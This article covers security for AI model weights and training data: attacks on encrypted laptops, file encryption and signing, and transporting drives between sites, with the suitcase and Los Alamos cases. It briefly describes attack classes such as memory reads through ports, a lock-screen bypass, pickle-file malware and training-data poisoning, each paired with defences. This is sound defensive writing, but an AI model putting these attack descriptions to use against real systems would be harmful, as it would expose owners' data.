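A thief can also wake a sleeping laptop, whose disk is already unlocked behind the lock screen. Some ports, including Thunderbolt, let a connected device read the computer's memory directly to speed up transfers. A thief with a suitable device can use such a port to copy the disk key from a locked laptop. Eclypsium cites Björn Ruytenberg's 2020 Thunderspy research, which showed that laptops then on sale were still vulnerable after years of attempted fixes.

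The main defence, kernel DMA protection, confines each connected device to the memory that Windows has assigned to it. It needs support from the laptop's firmware, so the owner of an older machine should check that the protection is on. If the laptop does not support it, the owner can disable the ports in the firmware settings.

Attackers can also bypass the lock screen. On 19 November 2026, Nightmare Eclipse published an attack called FastUnlock, which exploits the Windows screen reader to run programs on a locked computer. The attacker must be at the keyboard, and at least one account on the laptop must be linked to an online Microsoft account. Nightmare Eclipse, whom Cybernews' *Disgruntled researcher cooks again* identifies as former Microsoft employee Abdelhamid Naceri, tested the attack on Windows 11 with the November updates installed. Infobae's *Fallo de Windows 11 permite saltar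 la pantalla de bloqueo* (2026) reported on 24 November that Microsoft was working on a fix, with its next regular updates due on 8 December.

Reports disagree about what the attacker gains. Cnews.cz's *Nová chyba umožňuje obejít zamykací obrazovku Windows 11* says that the programs run under a restricted account with no access to other users' data. TechSpot's *A new Windows zero-day reportedly gets past BitLocker* (2026) says the attacker can access the user's files, and Tom's Hardware's *New Windows 11 lock screen zero-day unlocks BitLocker-protected PCs* repeats an administrator's claim on Reddit that programs run as the logged-in user.

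The best evidence comes from ThreatLocker, a security company that reproduced the attack. Its researcher got into the restricted account and copied a file onto the laptop, which falls short of reading the owner's documents. That access may still be enough to steal a model, because people often keep large files outside their personal folders, in a folder at the top level of the disk, which Windows by default lets other accounts on the computer read.

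ThreatLocker recommends a startup PIN, but Cybernews notes that it helps only if the laptop is off or hibernated.

### Unlocked: when the owner is logged in

Once the owner has logged in, disk encryption does not protect files from programs the owner runs. Malicious software running with the owner's permissions can open a weight file just as the owner's tools do, and Windows decrypts the file for it. The software can then upload the file, so the attacker does not need physical access to the laptop.

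People who work with AI models can also get malware from model files. Files in Python's pickle format can run code as they load, so an engineer who tries out a stranger's model may infect the laptop that holds the company's own model.

An organisation can reduce this risk by allowing only approved programs to run and by blocking large uploads to unfamiliar addresses. Keeping the weights in a separate encrypted container that is opened only when needed also helps. If the engineer uses the model for two hours a week, malicious software that can only read open files can copy the weights only during those two hours, instead of throughout the working week. But software that stays on the laptop can wait until the container is opened or record its passphrase. If the weights are valuable enough for an attacker to do this, the owner should use a separate laptop with no internet connection.

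Someone can also grab a laptop while it is unlocked. In a San Francisco library in 2013, FBI agents distracted Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, and took his laptop while he was logged in, so its disk encryption did not protect his data. Locking the screen after a short idle time is little help, because whoever takes the laptop can keep pressing keys. A tether that shuts the laptop down when someone takes it from the user would work better.

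### Attacks and countermeasures

In the table, "PIN" means a PIN that the laptop demands at startup.

| Attack | State of the device | Does a PIN stop it? | Other countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YellowKey | Off | Yes, as published | Windows update of June 2026 |
| Microsoft's four flaws of 2025 | Off | Yes | Update of July 2025, and the full move to the newer certificate |
| Recording the key between TPM and processor | Off | Yes | A TPM inside the processor |
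| Resetting the count of wrong PIN guesses | Off | Only a long one, preferably with letters | Firmware updates, where available |
| Altering the laptop to record the password | Off, then back with its owner | No | Keeping the laptop within reach; seals; a TPM, against changed startup software |
| Faults in an encrypting drive | Off or unplugged | Does not apply | Software encryption on top of the drive's own |
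| Getting the recovery key from Microsoft or an employer | Any | No | Restricting who can get the key; replacing it after removal |
| Reading keys from memory chips | Asleep or running | Only after shutdown or hibernation | Memory encryption |
| Reading memory through a fast port | Asleep or running | Only after shutdown or hibernation | Kernel DMA protection; disabling the port |
| FastUnlock | Asleep or locked | Only after shutdown or hibernation | Using only local accounts; Microsoft's patch, once released |
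| Malicious software | Unlocked | No | Approved programs only; a separate offline laptop |
| Snatching an open laptop | Unlocked | No | A tether that shuts the laptop down |

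## Encrypting and signing the files themselves

Many attacks on encrypted laptops give the attacker an unlocked disk. If the owner has also encrypted the weight file itself and keeps the key somewhere else, the attacker still cannot read the file. The recipient cannot tell from encryption alone who made the file, so the owner should also sign it.

### Why encrypt a file that goes onto an encrypted drive

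A separately encrypted file stays encrypted when it is copied, whether an engineer puts it on a memory stick or a backup program uploads it to a cloud account. With disk encryption alone, the laptop would decrypt the file as it copied or uploaded it. Malicious software on an unlocked laptop also cannot read a separately encrypted file until somebody opens it.

Encrypting each file separately also lets the owner decide who can open it. A drive's password unlocks everything on the drive, but with separate encryption the same drive can carry a model that only the engineers can open and patient notes that only the doctors can open. The courier and the IT staff who hold the laptop's recovery key don't need keys to the files.

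Encryption doesn't protect a file from theft if the key is in the same folder, because a thief takes both. The protection also ends when the recipient decrypts the file, and many people then save the decrypted copy and forget about it.

The owner should encrypt the file before it reaches the drive. If an engineer copies readable weights to a drive, encrypts them there and deletes the readable copy, much of that copy may remain, because deleting a file usually only marks its space as free. The open-source program age can avoid this by encrypting data as it arrives. An example command in pkg.go.dev's *age* (2026) packs a folder and feeds it directly into age, so only the encrypted result reaches the drive.

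### Authenticated encryption and its size limit

XTS-AES, the usual method for encrypting disks, does not detect changes to the data. Authenticated encryption detects them by adding a tag, a check value that is usually 16 bytes long and that nobody can compute without the key. The most common form is Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which Dworkin (2007) specified for NIST in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*.

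GCM doesn't put the data itself through AES. It uses AES to encrypt a counter that goes up by one for every 16-byte block, and combines the result with the data:

C<sub>i</sub> = P<sub>i</sub> ⊕ E<sub>K</sub>(nonce, counter<sub>i</sub>)

P, C and E mean the same as they did for disk encryption. The nonce is a value, normally 96 bits long, that the software must use only once with each key. The recipient's software produces the same stream from the key, nonce and counter, and combines it with the encrypted data to recover the original.

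To make the tag, the software works through the encrypted blocks in order:

Y<sub>i</sub> = (Y<sub>i−1</sub> ⊕ C<sub>i</sub>) • H

H is a secret value derived from the key, and • is a kind of multiplication for 128-bit blocks. The software adds a block recording the data's length, then encrypts the last Y to get the tag. If someone changes even one bit of the file, the recipient's software calculates a different tag and returns an error instead of the data. The tag can also cover information that must stay readable, such as the model's name and version.

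The counter has 32 bits, so it can take 2<sup>32</sup> values. GCM reserves one for the tag and leaves one unused, which limits the data under one key and nonce to:

(2<sup>32</sup> − 2) × 16 = 68,719,476,704 bytes

That is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB, or about 68.7 GB. (The limit is easy to get wrong. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2017) records a report that an internet standard of 2008 gives it as one byte too many.)

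Past the limit, the counter would repeat, and so would the stream. Reusing a nonce with the same key also repeats the stream. Suppose a developer encrypts an open model and a private fine-tuned version of it with the same key and nonce. A thief with both encrypted files can combine them with ⊕, which cancels out the stream. The thief can then recover the private model by combining the result with the open model, which anyone can download. Repeated nonces can also reveal H, and the thief could then forge tags. Dworkin considers unique nonces almost as important as keeping the key secret.

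A 140 GB weight file is too big for one pass of GCM and needs at least three. Developers often publish large models as many files of a few gigabytes each, which fit easily, but anyone who packs them into one archive for the trip will exceed the limit.

NIST asked in its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) whether to approve versions of GCM with longer nonces or new ways of deriving keys. It also expects a different design, called an accordion mode, to relax the limits on message size and reduce the harm if a nonce repeats.

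### Chunks, and how to number them

Three pieces of about 47 GB would satisfy the rule, but software should not release any decrypted data until it has checked the tag, so it would have to read each piece to the end before releasing any of its weights. Practical formats therefore use much smaller chunks, each with its own tag.

When each chunk has its own tag, an attacker who cannot read the chunks can still swap, repeat or remove them, and those left in the file will still pass their checks. Swapping two chunks of a weight file would put thousands of weights in the wrong places. If someone cuts the end off a file of training examples, the developer might train on the shortened set without noticing.

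Hoang, Reyhanitabar and colleagues (2015), in *Online Authenticated-Encryption and its Nonce-Reuse Misuse-Resistance*, described a scheme called STREAM that deals with this. The age format uses a variant of it. According to the format's specification, which C2SP, a project for cryptography standards, publishes, age splits the data into chunks of 64 KiB (65,536 bytes). It encrypts each one with ChaCha20-Poly1305, another method of authenticated encryption, and a 12-byte nonce in two parts:

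nonce = chunk number (11 bytes), then 1 for the last chunk or 0 for any other (1 byte)

The recipient's software counts chunks as it reads them and uses that count, not a number stored in the file, to build each nonce. A chunk in the wrong place therefore fails its check.

| Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Changing data within a chunk | The chunk's tag |
| Swapping, repeating or removing chunks in the middle | The chunk number |
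| Cutting off the end of the file | The marker for the last chunk |
| Inserting a chunk from another file | A new key for every file |
| Replacing the whole file with an older one | Nothing in the format; the recipient has to check the version |

If the file ends without a valid last chunk, the software must report an error. By then it may have passed nearly all of the data to another program, so the user has to discard that data.

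For a 1 TB file, the arithmetic is as follows:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 15.26 million chunks

15.26 million × 16 bytes ≈ 244 MB of tags

This adds about 0.024 per cent to the file's size but lets a program read a small part of the file without decrypting the rest. To read data 600 GB into the file, for example, the program can go straight to chunk 9,155,273, counting from 0.

Using a counter for nonces also avoids a limit on random ones. NIST allows only 2<sup>32</sup> encryptions under one key if the software picks GCM's nonces at random, because beyond that the risk of a repeat is too high. With 64 KiB chunks, that limit is 281 TB, which is enough for any one model but perhaps not for an organisation that uses the same key for years. The 11-byte counter in age cannot realistically run out, and the code in Debian's *stream.go* treats that event as unreachable.

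Encrypting a file takes little time compared with copying it. In *CryptoTensors*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) used AES-GCM with a 256-bit key to encrypt a roughly 300 MiB table of weights on a server in 0.0458 seconds. At that rate, about 6.9 GB a second, encrypting 1 TB would take roughly two and a half minutes. A drive that writes 1 GB a second would need about 17 minutes to store 1 TB, so even a computer that encrypts at a sixth of the server's speed would keep up with it.

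### One file, several recipients

Envelope encryption is the usual way to send a file to someone with a key pair. The software encrypts the file with a random data key, then encrypts (wraps) that key with the recipient's public key and stores the wrapped key at the start of the encrypted file.

In age's standard method for key pairs, the sender's software creates a new temporary key pair for each recipient and each file. It combines the temporary private key with the recipient's public key to get a shared secret. The recipient's software can compute the same secret from the recipient's private key and the temporary public key, which is in the file. Both sides derive the wrapping key from this secret. The sender's software then discards the temporary private key, so the sender cannot open the file unless they are also a recipient.

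Each recipient adds only 98 bytes to the file, so a developer sending a 1 TB model to three laboratories can encrypt it once and put identical copies on all three drives. The developer can add a fourth recipient later by wrapping the data key again. Removing a recipient is harder, because anyone who has opened the file may have kept the data key or the weights.

Key pairs work well for deliveries to an air-gapped network. The recipient generates the pair on a machine inside the network and sends out only the public key, which the sender uses to encrypt the files. Anyone who steals the drive in transit would have to get into that network to find the private key, and nobody outside it, including the sender, has a password to reveal.

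The recipient can better protect the private key by generating it on a hardware token, a small device that unwraps data keys internally and is designed never to release its private key. A thief then needs the encrypted file, the token and usually its PIN, and the token limits PIN guesses. But once the owner plugs in the token, malicious software on the computer can use it to unwrap a key. A token that requires a touch for each operation makes this harder to do unnoticed, although the software can still copy the weights once the owner has opened them. Tokens also break and get lost, so it is sensible to wrap the data key for a second token and lock that one away.

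IETF's *SAFE* (2026), a draft for another file format, would let a sender require both a passphrase and a private key, in sequence, from the same recipient. It also splits files into blocks that software can decrypt individually. The draft was a work in progress, due to expire on 3 September 2026, so it isn't yet a safe choice for files that have to stay readable.

### Splitting a key between people

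If an owner wants no single person to be able to open a copy, cutting the key in half is a poor way to arrange it. A thief with half of a 128-bit key has only 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities left to try, which would take about seven months at a trillion guesses a second. The owner also loses the key if either half goes missing.

Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It relies on two points determining a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point elsewhere on the line.

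Suppose that the secret is 14, and that all arithmetic wraps round at 17, so that 17 counts as 0 and 19 as 2. The owner picks a random slope between 0 and 16, say 5, and calculates three shares:

share 1 = 14 + 5 × 1 = 19, which becomes 2

share 2 = 14 + 5 × 2 = 24, which becomes 7

share 3 = 14 + 5 × 3 = 29, which becomes 12

The holders of shares 1 and 3 see the line rise by 10 in two steps, so its slope is 5. One step back from share 1 is 2 − 5 = −3, which is 14 modulo 17, the secret. Any other pair of shares gives the same answer. The holder of share 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 17 possible secrets fits that share with exactly one slope. Real software does the same with numbers as large as the key, and can require, for instance, three of five people by using a curve instead of a line.

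If there is an independent 5 per cent chance that each holder loses their share, the chance of losing two or more, and with them the key, is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

One person holding the whole key would have a 5 per cent chance of losing it. The same calculation applies to theft, so two-of-three splitting reduces both risks. Both risks are much higher if all three people keep their shares in the same office safe.

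The basic method does not detect a false share. If two people combine a genuine share with a false one, they get a wrong key. Authenticated encryption will reject it, but they won't know whose share was wrong. The key is most vulnerable when the holders reassemble it, because malicious software on the computer they use can copy the whole key.

### Quantum computers and stored copies

A thief who cannot open an encrypted file today can keep it and wait. A large enough quantum computer, if one is built, could calculate a private key from its public key for the common kinds of key pair, including the one in age's original method. The thief could then unwrap the data key and read the file. The owner can rewrap the data key in their own copies but not in the stolen one, so the wrapping has to be quantum-resistant from the start.

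AES-256 is in less danger from quantum computers. The best quantum attack known speeds up the search for the key, reducing it from 2<sup>256</sup> steps to about 2<sup>128</sup>, which is still far too many to carry out. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA and five other security agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, treats AES-256 as quantum-resistant.

Keys in age are shorter, at 128 bits, but this is a much smaller worry than the wrapping. A quantum search would need about 2<sup>64</sup> steps, one after another, which would take more than half a million years at one step per microsecond. Extra machines help much less than with ordinary guessing, because a million of them would cut the time only by a factor of a thousand.

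By August 2026, pkg.go.dev listed quantum-resistant encryption among age's features. The code comments in Debian's *age.go* recommend a "hybrid" type of key for most uses. Hybrid methods normally combine an established kind of key pair with a quantum-resistant one, so that an attacker has to break both. This is sensible because the new methods have had much less testing. The sender should check which type of public key the recipient has supplied, because wrapping a data key with the older type gives no protection against quantum computers. Encrypting a file only with a strong passphrase avoids the problem because it involves no key pair.

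Because patient notes stay sensitive long after a model's weights have lost their value, training data has the stronger claim to quantum-resistant wrapping.

### Encrypted weights that load in parts

Programs that run models generally cannot read a file encrypted with age. The user has to decrypt it first, usually to disk, which leaves a readable copy of the whole model there. Zhu and colleagues designed the CryptoTensors format so that a program can decrypt weights straight into memory and load only the parts it needs.

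The format extends Safetensors, a common file format for weights. A Safetensors file starts with a readable header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a table of weights). The weights come after the header. If an owner encrypts the whole file in the ordinary way, a program can no longer read the header to find a particular tensor.

CryptoTensors leaves the header readable but signs it, and encrypts each tensor with its own random data key. A master key wraps all these data keys. To open a file, the program takes the following steps:

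1. It checks the signature on the header, so that it can trust the positions, wrapped keys and tags stored there.
2. It checks any conditions that the owner has set for the computer.
3. It gets the master key from a local file or a key server, which can demand evidence about the recipient's hardware first.
4. It unwraps the data key for each tensor the user needs, then decrypts and checks that tensor.

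A tensor with two-byte weights would need about 34 billion of them to reach GCM's size limit, so the format can do without chunks.

The researchers tested a prototype on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The encryption added only 178 KB to the largest model's file. Saving an encrypted model took about 60 per cent longer on average. Loading slowed down much more, as these times in seconds show for two widely used programs, Transformers and vLLM:

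| Model | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 billion | 4.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 27.1 |
| 32 billion | 21.2 | 107.7 | 7.6 | 111.9 |

Zhu and colleagues put the average slowdown in vLLM at about eight times, but their measurements for the six models average about thirteen. Once the model had loaded, it generated text at nearly the same speed as before. An engineer who loads a model once a day can tolerate a two-minute wait at startup. Most of that wait is also avoidable, because the prototype spent only about 14 per cent of the loading time for a 300 MiB tensor on decryption and nearly all the rest on copying data in memory.

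Encrypting only some of the tensors is faster than encrypting them all. When the researchers encrypted a random tenth of them, saving the model took only about 5 per cent longer. They suggest that encrypting just the private or fine-tuned parts gives strong confidentiality, but they measured only speed and memory and did not test whether a thief could repair the model. If the base model is open and the owner encrypts every tensor that fine-tuning changed, the thief gains nothing from the rest, which is already public. If the model is closed and only a tenth of the tensors are encrypted, the thief would have the other 90 per cent and might be able to retrain the missing ones, so encrypting everything is safer.

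The readable header reveals the names and shapes of the tensors, which show much of the model's architecture. An owner who wants to keep these details secret can put the file inside an ordinary encrypted container for the journey. Storing the master key locally also weakens the conditions on the computer, because anyone who has the key can write a program that ignores them.

Zhu and colleagues also mention Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML, which can run encrypted models but only in certain formats, and CoreWeave's Tensorizer, which encrypts in chunks but has limited key management. All three decrypt the weights before using them, because computing on encrypted data takes several minutes per pass even for a model of 100 million parameters, according to the researchers.

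### Signing a model or a dataset

Authenticated encryption shows that nobody without the data key has changed a file. But anyone with the recipient's public key can make a new encrypted file. If a file has three recipients, each has the data key and could alter the contents for the other two. The owner has to sign a model to show where it came from.

A model is usually a folder containing the weights, settings and the tokeniser, the file that determines how the software splits text into pieces. If the owner signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions. To prevent this, the owner usually signs a manifest, a list of every file in the folder with its hash, so that one signature covers the whole set.

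Version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models came out in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) project that works with models of any format and size. The tool signs a manifest that contains the path and hash of each file (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). To verify a model, the recipient's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest. This requires reading the whole model, which takes about 36 minutes for 1 TB on a drive that reads 460 megabytes a second.

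OpenSSF lets signers use an ordinary key pair, a self-issued certificate, or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online identity such as a work email account. With Sigstore, nobody has to guard a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives an example in which the recipient checks a signature by specifying the identity they expect and the service that confirms it. Signing with Sigstore needs an internet connection, so a key pair is simpler for an isolated laboratory. The recipient must then get the signer's public key separately from the drive, as with a reference hash.

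HiddenLayer, a security company that helped lead the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard. Wide adoption would let people who carry open models into air-gapped networks check a publisher's signature instead of relying on hashes from a web page.

The same method works for training data. A talk at SciPy (2025) proposed putting models, datasets and related files into a single manifest. The NSA recommends that organisations sign the original version of a dataset and that anyone who later changes it sign the new version. The developer can then trace a problem found after training to a particular revision. The NSA also recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data. These are less urgent than quantum-resistant wrapping, because an owner can re-sign an old dataset with a new method before quantum computers arrive, and a later forgery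 does no harm to someone who has already checked the genuine signature.

For an off-site copy, it is best to sign the unencrypted files first, then encrypt them in one package with the manifest and signature. A thief then cannot see what the model is or who signed it. After decrypting the package, the recipient can keep the signature and use it to check the files again months later, for instance if the laptop has been out of sight.

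### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these exact files, but not that the files were safe at the time. If an insider planted a backdoor during training, the developer will unknowingly sign it with the rest of the model, and the signature will protect it from changes too. A signed file in Python's pickle format can still run harmful code when someone opens it.

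The NSA guidance describes two attacks on public training data, and hashes help against only one of them. The first targets datasets that are lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy expired addresses from the list and put new content there, for as little as $60 in the case of one well-known image dataset. If the list includes a hash of each original item, the person downloading the data will notice the replacement. The second targets Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month. Someone who makes malicious edits just before the snapshot gets them into the official copy, and by one estimate in the guidance this could affect up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. The hash of that copy will still match, because it is computed after the edits are made.

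Attackers can also exploit old signatures, as they did with Windows startup programs. A thief could replace a model on a drive with an earlier, faulty version that still carries the same developer's valid signature. The recipient should check that the manifest lists the version they expected.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) looks ahead to tamper-proof records of a model's metadata, which could include the data and tests behind it. These records would give a recipient more information than a signature alone, but the signer can still record false information. A hospital that receives a signed model should therefore test it on its own cases before using it, and should prefer formats that cannot contain code, such as Safetensors.

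## Carrying drives from one site to another

A courier can carry an encrypted, signed model without being able to read it. But the courier can still lose the drive, and someone can tamper with it on the way. The drive can also bring malicious software into the recipient's network.

### When a courier is faster than a network

Network operators quote speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so:

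time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

For 80 TB at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), that gives:

80,000,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 640,000 seconds, or about 7.4 days

| Material | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 70 billion parameters (140 GB) | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
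| Checkpoint for resuming training (34 TB) | 31 days | 3.1 days | 7.6 hours |
| Training set (80 TB) | 74 days | 7.4 days | 18 hours |

These times assume that the transfer has the whole link to itself day and night, which is rare on an office connection.

The delivery time for a courier has to include copying at both ends. Suppose the owner spreads the 80 TB over eleven 8 TB drives that read and write 460 megabytes a second. Filling all eleven at once takes 4.4 hours, and copying the data off them takes another 4.4. With a 12-hour journey, the total is about 21 hours, which is faster than any link below about 8.6 Gbit/s. If the owner copies the drives one after another, the total rises to four and a half days, which is still faster than a 1 Gbit/s link but much slower than a 10 Gbit/s one.

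Speed is seldom a good reason to carry a model on a drive, since sending 140 GB over a network takes only about three hours even at 100 Mbit/s. If both routes are available, an encrypted network transfer is usually safer because there is no drive to lose. An interrupted transfer can also resume, whereas losing a drive means starting again. Couriers make sense for very large training sets, air-gapped destinations, and sites where a security rule deliberately keeps the network slow.

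### Four suitcases to Malaysia

In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data in their luggage. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that each engineer had a suitcase with 15 hard drives, and the drives contained 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which US export controls make hard to obtain in China. It flew the data in because sending it over the internet could have taken months. That is believable for a slow international connection, given the 74 days in the table.

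Some other outlets took 80 TB to be the capacity of each of the 60 drives, which gave a total of 4.8 petabytes (4,800 TB). This is almost certainly a mistake. If 80 TB was the total, each drive held about 1.3 TB, an ordinary size. The largest hard drives at the time held about 36 TB, so 60 of them would have held less than half of 4.8 petabytes. Flash drives of more than 100 TB did exist, but they were expensive data-centre parts, and the Journal describes hard drives.

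The company's engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew major changes would be hard once the data had left. This is a drawback of using couriers. Over a network, someone who finds a faulty folder can replace it the same day.

Carrying so many drives also raises the chance that at least one will fail. If each drive has a 1 per cent chance of arriving unreadable, the chance of at least one unreadable drive among the 60 is 1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 45 per cent. The sender should pack spare copies or be ready to send the missing 1.3 TB over the network, which takes about 30 hours at 100 Mbit/s.

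On a trip the year before, the engineers had packed the drives into one piece of luggage. This time they used four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs. Splitting up the drives also meant that if one suitcase went missing, they would lose a quarter of the data instead of all of it, but they had to keep track of four bags.

The engineers went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. This was much less data than they had brought, but probably more valuable, because it was the product of the rented computing. They could probably have sent it over the network, since 500 gigabytes would take about 11 hours at 100 Mbit/s. Huang and Lin do not explain why the engineers carried it or mention whether the drives were encrypted.

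### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, runs a supercomputer called Venado. OpenAI promised in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* to put o1 or a related reasoning model on it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August 2025 that Venado was running o3 and had moved to a classified network earlier that year. NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, published almost the same announcement. Neither announcement mentions how the weights got to Venado.

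The best-known account of the delivery is Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Keating reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Keating visited the laboratory and interviewed its staff in January 2026, so he may well have heard this from someone who was there, but he gives no source for it. *The classified frontier*, an essay from the newsletter Exponential View, told the same story about two weeks later but added no new evidence, so the story is plausible but rests on Keating's account alone.

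The essay also explains that OpenAI carried the weights because Venado was on a classified, air-gapped network. The dates do not quite fit, since Vox puts the move to the secure network in August, three months after the delivery. But the laboratory had planned the move since January, and Keating describes its computers as closed off from the wider internet in any case. OpenAI may also have been unwilling to send its leading model's weights over any network.

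Armed guards make robbery less likely, and a locked briefcase stops someone from quietly swapping a drive. Neither protects the weights once a thief has the briefcase, so the drives would also need encryption. Keating does not mention encryption, though it would be surprising if OpenAI had left it out. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a model with a trillion parameters fits on a single portable drive, so the extra briefcases may have held spare copies.

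### Drives as a security rule

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for the most sensitive models, would require couriers for some transfers. Version 0.1, published in March, is a preliminary draft from the task force preparing for SL5. The standard would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", air-gapped areas containing only the computers that work directly with the weights. As at RAND's SL4, hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave.

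Under the draft, each enclave must be in a single building, and a developer may not connect two enclaves directly by network. Any transfer too big for the outbound limit must go on encrypted physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards". The draft lets the organisation choose both the safeguards and the limit. If the limit were 5 per cent of the model's size per year, RAND's example for SL4, sending one full copy through the outbound link would take 20 years. In practice, a developer who wants the same model in two enclaves has to send a drive.

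Thiergart and colleagues warn that this could make it infeasible to train one model at several sites. Computers that train a model together normally share their corrections to the weights every few seconds. As a speculative alternative, the draft suggests exchanging these corrections once a day, on drives carried between sites, during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

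The drives could easily hold the corrections for a trillion parameters, which take up 2 TB at two bytes each and can be copied in 72 minutes at 460 megabytes a second. But the delay would leave each site training alone for a day, perhaps for thousands of steps, and the two versions of the model would diverge.

Daily deliveries also create many chances for something to go wrong. If two sites each send a drive every day for 90 days, couriers make 180 trips. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the drive on each trip, the chance of at least one loss is about 16 per cent.

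A network link might be safer than that many trips. The draft already allows links between sites for the less sensitive parts of its network, protected by at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such links can withstand attacks by a state over long distances. One argument for drives is that people tend to notice when one goes missing, whereas a compromised encryption device could leak data for months undetected.

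The rule has a weakness, however, because an approved drive can carry out a whole model, which the limit on the link exists to prevent. An attacker who can get a false transfer approved does not need to defeat the hardware. The draft requires two people to authorise critical operations involving protected models, and exporting one to a drive should count as such an operation.

### The steps of a transfer

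Control MP-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) covers the transport of storage media. It requires an organisation to protect media outside its controlled areas, remain accountable for them, document the transport, and allow only authorised people to take part. These people can include outside couriers.

SP 800-171 is a shorter set of rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. Its third revision, which csf.tools' *Media Protection* summarises, repeats the first three duties for media holding this information. Neither document is usually compulsory for a developer's own weights, but together they make a good checklist.

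**Inventory.** Before the drive leaves, the sender fills in the drive's entry in the register of copies and lists every file with its hash. If the drive disappears, the sender then knows which model or whose records were on it.

The sender encrypts and signs the files before copying them to the drive. NIST lists both encryption and locked containers as ways to protect media in transport. myctrl.tools' *Media Protection* reproduces the rule from the second revision of SP 800-171, which requires contractors to encrypt media in transport unless physical safeguards protect the media instead. That exception is a poor fit for model weights, because a thief who steals a locked case can break it open and read an unencrypted drive.

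**Sealing.** The sender puts the drive in a tamper-evident bag with a unique number and tells the recipient the number separately. To hide the tampering, an attacker who opens the bag has to repair it or make a convincing copy with the same number. The recipient has to know what an intact seal looks like. The outside of the parcel should carry a neutral code, since a thief could use a label such as "model weights" to identify which parcel to take.

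When two couriers travel together, neither can easily copy or swap the drive without the other noticing, and one can stay with it when the other steps away. A second courier is little help against armed robbers. For an encrypted copy of an ordinary model, an employee travelling alone or a commercial courier may be good enough. An unreleased frontier model justifies sending two people, because a state that copies the encrypted drive can keep the copy and wait for the key to leak.

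If the sender encrypted the files with the recipient's public key, no passphrase or PIN needs to be sent. Otherwise, the sender should wait until the recipient confirms that the drive has arrived with its seal intact, then give them the passphrase or PIN by phone, using a number the sender already had. That way, a courier who is bribed or threatened has no passphrase or PIN to reveal.

**The custody log.** Everyone who takes over the drive signs for it and notes the time and the state of the seal. Suppose a company sends a 140 GB model to a hospital with an air-gapped network. Its log might look like this:

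| Time | Handed over by | Received by | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Company security officer | Two couriers | Intact |
| 13:45 | Two couriers | Hospital reception | Not checked |
| 16:20 | Hospital reception | Hospital IT manager | Intact |

The drive was at a reception desk for more than two and a half hours, and no particular person was responsible for it. An optional addition to MP-5 requires an identified custodian throughout the journey. One custodian can hand the drive to another as long as it is always clear who has it. FedRAMP's *Media Protection*, a page from the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, lists MP-5 in the baselines for Classes C and D but does not include the custodian rule in any baseline. A cloud company could therefore meet its baseline with a log like the hospital's.

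**Inspection.** The recipient compares the seal and serial number with the sender's record before connecting the drive to anything. NIST lists changed packaging and travel to high-risk places as reasons to look for tampering. For critical hardware at SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Few hospitals could do this. A cheaper precaution is to connect the drive only to a computer that the recipient can do without.

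**Checking the files.** The recipient verifies the files' signature and hashes on an isolated computer. A failed check may only mean that the drive is damaged, but the recipient should report it to the sender rather than retry until the files load.

**Return or destruction.** The sender should keep the drive's entry in the register open until the recipient returns the drive or confirms its destruction. NIST has an optional rule requiring two qualified people to erase media together, partly to prevent false claims that media were erased.

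Cloud companies rent out appliances that handle many of these steps. Microsoft's Azure Data Box, for example, is a rugged storage box that the customer fills and sends to a Microsoft data centre. The box encrypts its contents with 256-bit AES and has tamper-evident stickers. The customer gets the unlock password from Microsoft's website, so the password does not travel with the box. Microsoft records each order's progress and erases the disks after uploading the data.

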